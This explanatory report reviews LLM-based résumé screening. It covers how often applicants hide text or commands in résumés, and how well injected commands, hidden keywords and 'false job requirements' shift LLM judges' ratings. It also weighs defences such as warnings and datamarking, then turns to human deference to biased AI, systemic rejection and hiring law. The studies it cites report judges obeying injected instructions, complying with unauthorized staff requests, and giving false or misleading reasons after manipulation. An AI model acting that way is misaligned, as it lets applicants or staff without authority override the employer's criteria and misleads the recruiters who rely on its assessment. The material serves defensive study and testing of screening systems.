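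Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, points out that the applicant's one constraint is that a person may also open the file. But screening software often extracts the text from a file regardless of how the page looks, so the file can contain words that reach the model but that no human reader will see. Some applicants use this to hide a command to the judge, and others to hide extra qualifications, such as a list of skills.

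### How many résumés contain hidden text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. They built two detectors. The rule-based one looks for text in the file that a reader would struggle to see, then uses an LLM to classify each suspicious passage as a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident. The image-based one uses a model to compare a picture of each page with the extracted text and flag anything in the text that is missing from the picture.

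The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers estimate from these checks that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the image-based detector's. The rule-based detector took just over a second per résumé and cost a hundredth of a cent. The image-based detector took 25 seconds and cost more than a cent, so they used the rule-based one for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

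Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. If 14% of the flags are false alarms, the detector's corrected figure is nearer 0.9%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain some. That would be some 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, more than twice as many as both detectors found.

Applicants hid text in résumés before LLMs were used to screen them. In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text until the end of 2023, presumably to fool keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of such résumés in hireEZ's matching product still grew, because people sent more applications.

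Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden qualifications, most often skills. Commands to the judge appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one, or about 140 résumés in total, one in 1,400 of all those examined. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports that 1% contained hidden instructions and that the trend is spreading rapidly. The 1% figure is more than ten times too high, and the claim of rapid spread doesn't fit the fall in 2025.

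hireEZ supplied the data, one of the researchers works there, and the company uses both detectors in its products. It therefore benefits if employers believe that hidden text is common and that its software can find it. The researchers released their code, but outsiders can't repeat the count because the résumés are private.

Other companies' figures vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse also estimates 1%, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), reprinted from the *New York Times*. ManpowerGroup later told The Independent that the 10% applies to one new system and that the share across all its résumés is probably in single digits.

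Surveys give much higher numbers. Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*, reports that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers told Greenhouse they had used hidden text or prompts. A survey gives a higher figure than a count of résumés because it includes people who hid text in only one of the many they sent, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 41% and Greenhouse's own estimate of 1%. Some respondents may have thought the question covered any use of AI to get past a filter.

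### Where ordinary tailoring ends

The only purpose of a hidden command is to steer the judge. Hidden qualifications are harder to classify because they may be true. For example, a nurse whose résumé says "four years in the ICU" might add "critical care" in hidden text, worried that the software will search for that exact phrase from the advertisement. The nurse does have critical care experience and could have stated it openly.

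Zhang and colleagues count this as an attack because the nurse hid the text and it is relevant to the job. The résumés were anonymised, so they couldn't check whether applicants had the skills listed in the hidden text. Their 1% probably includes both lies and true statements.

Hidden qualifications also read like any other part of a résumé, so software that looks for suspicious wording won't detect them. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés. Two found only 5% and 7% of the cases. The third found 87% but also flagged nearly every honest résumé. The comparison with the researchers' own two detectors is a little unfair, since they used only cases that both of those had already caught.

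Most tailoring is harmless. An applicant may put the most relevant job first or borrow the advertisement's wording, and three in four job seekers in Greenhouse's survey used AI to polish their applications. A reasonable test is whether the statement is true and the applicant would be happy for a recruiter to read it. The nurse's hidden phrase is true, but it fails because the nurse would not want a recruiter to read it. An invented qualification in plain view also fails, because it is false.

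Open self-praise passes this test and can still distort a ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten equally qualified applicants for an IT support job. They then gave one résumé an extra sentence that praised the applicant but mentioned no new qualification. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, that applicant rose by an average of 4.2 places. The average position among ten is 5.5, so the applicant usually ended up first or second. GPT-4o mini moved the applicant up by only 0.6 places.

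A direct command in a résumé raised the applicant by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o mini. Baxi and colleagues also tested groups in which five applicants had ten years' experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek, a command in the résumé of a less experienced applicant raised that applicant by 6.5 places. Only four others had as little experience, so the applicant must have overtaken people with twice as much.

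With DeepSeek, the advantage fell towards zero once about 80% of the applicants had added the sentence, because it no longer set anyone apart. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, though, an applicant who adds the sentence will usually be the only one in a group of ten to do so.

Some applicants think hidden text is fair. A technology consultant told The Star that if recruitment agencies can use AI to screen CVs, he can surely use it too. But if he gets a place on a shortlist this way, another applicant who also didn't choose the software misses out.

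### How often hidden text works

Zhang and colleagues counted attempts but deliberately didn't test whether any succeeded. Applicants' own accounts are a poor guide to whether the trick works. One graduate told The Star that about 60 applications with an ordinary résumé led to one interview, and about 30 with a hidden prompt led to six. But she may have applied for different jobs the second time, and applicants the trick didn't help are less likely to appear in news stories.

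Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, ran a controlled test with 150 pairs of a real LinkedIn profile and a job advertisement. Each judge rated the applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers then added text of one of four kinds and counted how often the rating rose. These are some of the percentages:

| Judge | Command | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
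|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6 | 82.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 |

"False job requirements" means text in the résumé claiming that the employer has relaxed its criteria. It was the most effective kind of attack against most judges, perhaps because the judge can still assess the candidate as instructed, but against the wrong criteria.

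An employer could create or remove much of this weakness by changing how much the model reasons. Over 90% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini when it did little reasoning, compared with about 20% when it reasoned at length. Employers who want to reduce reasoning to save money should repeat this kind of test first.

The smaller percentages may partly reflect random variation between readings, because Mu and colleagues counted any rise as a success. Their clearest evidence comes from a few applicants whom all three human reviewers had rejected. The models accepted 5.3% of these applicants based on their original résumés and 42.2% after the researchers tampered with the résumés.

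Hidden keywords were the least effective kind of hidden text for nearly every judge, and they are the kind closest to what Zhang and colleagues mostly found in real résumés. They may work better in practice than in this test, because many products sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and search those for keywords before any LLM evaluates the application. A hidden skill can get an applicant through that search.

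### Marking what the applicant wrote

In their second experiment, Roy and colleagues tested whether a judge can learn from its prompt which text to obey. The requests they put inside résumés dictated the verdict, claimed that a manager had approved an exception, or asked the judge to accept weaker evidence. They gave the résumés to the same four open-weight models, first as plain text and then with various protections.

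The simplest defence was a warning to the model that the résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions. Other defences put markers before and after the résumé, encoded the whole résumé, or replaced every space in it with a special character. The last method, called datamarking, marks the text as the applicant's at every word.

Separating the résumé from the instructions in this way reportedly reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but the effect varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B ignored all the requests after the warning alone. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved greatly with datamarking, but Nemotron-3 Ultra continued to comply. An employer therefore has to test the protection on the model it uses.

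Staff may also want to influence the judge. For example, a recruiter at the hospital might type a request to drop the intensive care requirement for a friend. Roy and colleagues tested requests like this from staff who had no authority to make them, and the models complied about 65% of the time. Adding a rule about who may change the criteria reduced this to 6%, and marking the request as the user's text reduced it to about 1%.

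The same request can be legitimate if it comes from someone authorised to approve exceptions, so refusing everything isn't a solution. In Roy and colleagues' system, the software logs the user in and tells the model who is asking, so a user gains nothing by typing that they are an administrator. With both protections in place, three of the four models carried out every authorised request, and all four complied with unauthorised ones much less often.

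These controls still rely on the model to follow the rule. Roy and colleagues say the software around the model has to establish who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential decisions. In the hospital's case, the software could prevent ordinary recruiters from waiving a requirement and record each waiver separately from the judge's assessment. The assessment would then show that the nurse lacks intensive care experience, and the waiver record would show who decided to overlook it.

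The tests used fixed attacks, but an applicant who could submit many versions and see the results might find one that gets past the markings. The tests also don't show how well the strongest closed models resist attacks.

### Right decision, wrong reasons

A judge can resist a request and still describe the applicant falsely. Roy and colleagues compared the judges' reasons with and without manipulation in 2,191 cases where the judge's normal decision was the opposite of what the manipulator wanted. The decision changed in 93 of these cases, and in all 93 the stated reasons had a new problem. This is expected, because the résumé was no stronger or weaker than before, so an honest reading couldn't support the new decision.

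In the other 2,098 cases the decision did not change, but in eight of them (0.4%) the judge's reasons were corrupted. For example, the judge might still reject a nurse but record a missing qualification as present. A test of decisions alone would have missed all eight. These errors matter if the hospital keeps the assessment, because a manager may later use it to consider the nurse for another post.

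When an attack succeeds, the model's explanation may also make it harder to notice. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, gave three applications for a data science job to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. Both versions chose a well-qualified applicant with a PhD. Wirth then hid a command in the CV of the weakest applicant, a business graduate who had worked only as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him.

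The standard version credited him with programming experience that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could discover by reading the CV. The reasoning version gave his being a native German speaker as the reason he would fit in best, and described the stronger applicant's research as too narrow. It didn't invent any skills, so a recruiter would find its reasons much harder to refute.

When the command was longer and less logical, the reasoning version left traces of the instructions in its recommendation. Wirth closely examined a few outputs from one family of models, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

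### What the defences cost honest applicants

Telling the judge to reject anyone who tries to cheat can also make it reject applicants who haven't. When Mu and colleagues tested this instruction on résumés that contained no attack, the share the judge accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%, so it rejected about a quarter of the applicants it had previously accepted.

Training the model to recognise foreign instructions did slightly less harm, with 35.9% of honest applicants accepted. Using both defences reduced acceptance to 26.8%, which means the model rejected over 40% of the honest applicants it would have accepted with no defence. The combination only about halved the success rate of the strongest attack, false job requirements, from 80.9% to 41.1%.

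Comparing the page with the extracted text is more precise, but it produces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector sometimes flagged decorative text, watermarks and leftovers from file conversion. Their image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. At the rates they found, a hospital that used the rule-based detector on 10,000 applications would get about 128 flags, about 18 of them for applicants who had hidden nothing.

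Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. Recruiters disagree on what to do next. One told The Star that she rejects applicants when she finds hidden text, and another said some managers see it as a sign of original thinking.

The hospital could avoid most of these disputes by giving the judge only the text that a reader can see on the page. That removes both hidden commands and hidden qualifications, and the hospital doesn't have to decide whether anyone meant to cheat. An applicant whose template hid text by accident would lose only words that no person could have read.

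ResumeShield, Barach's open-source program, combines this with other protections. It removes text that wouldn't appear on the page, cleans up unusual characters, and deletes phrases that seem to address the judge. It then puts markers around the remaining text and tells the model to treat the marked text as data. Barach tested it on 104 artificial documents, 72 of which contained an attack. Every attack succeeded without the program and none succeeded with it. The markers alone also stopped every attack, but the first three steps alone let 16.7% of attacks through.

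That perfect result is weak evidence that the markers would protect an LLM judge. The judge in the test was a simple program, not an LLM, and Barach wrote it to obey commands outside the markers and ignore commands inside them, so the markers couldn't fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects real models to do worse, as Nemotron did in Roy and colleagues' experiment. ResumeShield also can't yet read PDF or word-processor files.

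Its detector is more promising. It caught 68 of the 72 attacks and flagged none of the 32 clean documents, though that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent. The four attacks it missed were all in plain view. Barach argues that rewording a command can fool a filter that looks for phrases, but hiding the command is suspicious whatever it says. To escape both checks, an applicant has to reword the command and leave it where a recruiter may read it.

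The same argument doesn't apply to a false qualification. A recruiter who reads "four years in the ICU" has no reason to be suspicious, and marking the sentence as evidence doesn't help, because the judge is supposed to treat it as evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that restricting what an AI system may do doesn't help either, since a résumé screener only gives a verdict. The hospital has to check the claim with the previous employer, whose answer doesn't depend on the résumé.

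## Human review, shared vendors and legal checks

A hospital can use an imperfect LLM judge if something else catches its mistakes. A manager might overrule a bad recommendation, though reviewers can also copy a tool's bias. A nurse whom one hospital wrongly rejects might get a fairer reading at the next, unless both use the same vendor's tool, and many employers do share a vendor. A court might stop employers from using a biased tool, but most of the relevant laws don't require a check on whether a tool picks good applicants.

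### Reviewers who copy the bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose job applicants online. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three applicants for interview. Four of the five applicants were similarly qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth had a work history suited to a different job.

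A participant who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often the White men were in the majority.

Participants did the first round alone and the other three with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose bias the researchers controlled. A neutral AI recommended one man from each group, and a severely biased one recommended both men from the same group. For moderate bias, the researchers used the preference for White applicants that they had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. These are the estimated shares of choices with a White majority:

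| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One man from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured White men | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White men | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, the AI favoured one group about three times in four, and the participants did much the same.

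People with a low opinion of the AI were still influenced by it. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, an AI that always favoured the other group over White candidates still cut the share of White majorities in high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted severe bias when it matched common racial stereotypes, but not when it ran against them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias more easily.

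Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that employers use in bias training. Their choices followed stereotypes up to 13 percentage points less often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment shows how bias spreads when applicants are about equally good. A participant with no reason to prefer any of the four could sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the results don't show whether people would follow a bad recommendation. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, but the researchers dropped the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unqualified applicant, so the table covers only the more attentive reviews.

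A careful reviewer could miss this kind of bias too, because it appears only over many decisions. Nothing looks wrong when an AI recommends two qualified White men for one job. An employer therefore needs matched-résumé tests as well as reviewers.

Reviewers don't always defer to AI. In the teacher recruitment trial by Awuah and colleagues, human screeners mostly ignored GPT-4's advice, even though GPT-4 alone outperformed them. A reviewer is useful only if they can tell which recommendations to reject, and neither study found reviewers who could.

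The researchers who ran the biased-AI experiment argue in a Brookings article that rules requiring a "human in the loop" are not enough. They would still keep people involved in the decision, because people are accountable and can adapt to unusual cases. It might help to have the hospital's managers record their own choice before they see the judge's, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The applications nobody reads

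Human reviewers may also never see some applicants. If the hospital's managers read only the shortlist, they can remove a weak nurse from it but can't add a good one whom the judge left off. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. At many of the other 79%, the reviewer may only glance at a score. Privacy International found that the two platforms it tested presented the algorithm's assessment as the default and explained little about how they had calculated it.

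The hospital could have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. If the judge had wrongly rejected 5% of them, a sample of 60 would contain at least one such mistake with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This would tell the hospital that it has a problem, but most of the wrongly rejected nurses would still be outside the sample.

### One vendor and 156 employers

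A nurse rejected by one hospital can apply to another, but the second hospital may use the same screening software. Bommasani and colleagues studied this using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games. Its tools were not LLM judges and didn't read résumés.

The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random players in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The researchers count the others as rejected, because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and were unlikely to consider anyone the model hadn't recommended.

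The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the records but had no veto over the findings.

The researchers looked for adverse impact, the American legal term for a selection method that puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. Then

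impact ratio = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.12

where 0.525 is the selection rate for both groups together. The ratio is below 0.8 and z is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the tool has adverse impact. With the same rates but only 40 applicants in each group, z would be 1.34, and the gap could easily be luck.

### How the disparities disappeared

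With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and White applicants, is 0.525 / 0.583 ≈ 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

The picture changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately:

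| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

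Opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out, as in the earlier example of electricians and nurses. But a large gap can also disappear from the total through dilution alone. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them. The shortfall of 11,513 recommendations means they were about 29 percentage points behind the most-selected group there. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, this comes to

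0.2587 × 28.8 ≈ 7.4 points

A group whose rate was 7.4 percentage points below the White rate of 58.3% would have an impact ratio of 0.87 and still pass. So the overall result can look acceptable even if no position favours Black applicants.

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. After the researchers corrected for this statistically, 82 of the 772 positions still showed adverse impact against Black applicants, down from 136. The true number may be higher, because only about 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did.

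The disparities appeared even though the game data didn't include anyone's name and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

### Rejected everywhere

Suppose four hospitals each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share of applicants whom all four reject is

0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

If all four run the same model on the same information, they reach the same verdict every time, so all four reject the same 40%. Different models from one vendor usually fall somewhere in between. For example, if half the applicants face a 60% chance of rejection at every hospital and the other half 20%, the average is still 40%, but now

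(0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2 ≈ 6.6%

of applicants get four rejections. The more the hospitals' verdicts depend on the same features of an applicant, the less a second application is worth.

Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, were recommended for none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so independent decisions would have given roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which allows for some positions being more selective than others, was also well below the real rates. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers many more people.

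Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them throughout that time. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models to see what would have happened if the applicants had applied more widely. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if applicants applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had originally applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

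These extra rejections aren't necessarily mistakes. Good screeners would also agree to reject an applicant who is poorly suited to every job, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications, designed to be equally appealing, to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce, but the companies had little reason to agree about applicants who were equally appealing. Real applicants differ much more, so separate employers would probably agree about them more often.

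None of the percentages can be applied to LLM judges. An employer can give an LLM its own criteria, and an LLM may score the same résumé differently the second time, which gives a repeat applicant another chance. But an LLM judge that misreads a certain kind of résumé will tend to do so for every employer that uses it. Changing vendors may not help, because two vendors can build on the same LLM. Bommasani and colleagues note that even models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or other components.

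### Could a lottery pass?

If a vendor sold the hospital a screener that ignored résumés and picked applicants at random, it would be useless for finding good nurses, but on average it would treat every group the same. If such a screener can pass a legal check, then passing the check doesn't show that a tool can judge applicants.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by race and sex. The law sets no minimum result and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks better applicants, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would satisfy the law and might well get a better audit result than a good screener.

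The audit can also miss the kind of disparity in the pymetrics data. The city lets a vendor combine records from several employers, and its example calculation seems to merge all the positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, but this requires enough applicants for each one. If a lottery picked half of a pool of 30 Black and 30 White applicants, the Black selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the White rate about one time in five, so auditors should also check for statistical significance.

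Enforcement is another weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

Under federal law, an employer has to defend the validity of a selection method only after someone has shown that it causes a disparity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers methods that have an adverse impact by race or sex, even if the employer didn't intend it. The employer can defend the method by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory method would work as well. An employer that selected applicants by lottery would probably never have to defend the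 method, because a lottery causes no systematic disparity.

The federal government has also become less interested in such cases, though applicants can still sue. In a 2025 executive order, Donald Trump, the US president, questioned this kind of liability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI tools.

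### Mobley v. Workday

The most important lawsuit so far is against Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used the software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court let the case continue because it found it plausible that Workday acted as its customers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Dunham (2026) overstates the ruling in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, writing that the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer.

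In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed people outside California to bring claims under the state's law because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters in California. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their work history. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

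On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse wider group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

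That is a fair objection to individual stories, since most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off. But the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it. The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's own bias tests, because the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

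The hearing in the case against Workday is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the company's software discriminated against anyone. Even a win for Workday would not show that its tools choose good applicants, because the case is about discrimination. The filings don't establish that the disputed features are LLM judges, but a ruling on when a vendor is liable would matter to companies that sell LLM judges.

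### State laws and the EU

Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by such tools. Legislators then moved its start to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so employers there may need to check which version applies. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

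These rules give employers a reason to test for bias and make it harder for them to blame the software. But a hospital could meet a duty not to discriminate by using the lottery, if it drew names fairly.

The EU's AI Act goes further by classing as high-risk any systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. This classification brings requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

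The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it automatically. This addresses the problem in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but awareness may not be enough, because many participants followed recommendations they thought were poor.

Of the Act's requirements, a lottery is most likely to fail the one on accuracy. A system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its provider must state how accurate it is. But the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for hiring or define the correct choice of applicant. A vendor may therefore measure accuracy by agreement with recruiters' past decisions. The lottery would fail that test, but a judge better than the recruiters could fail it too.
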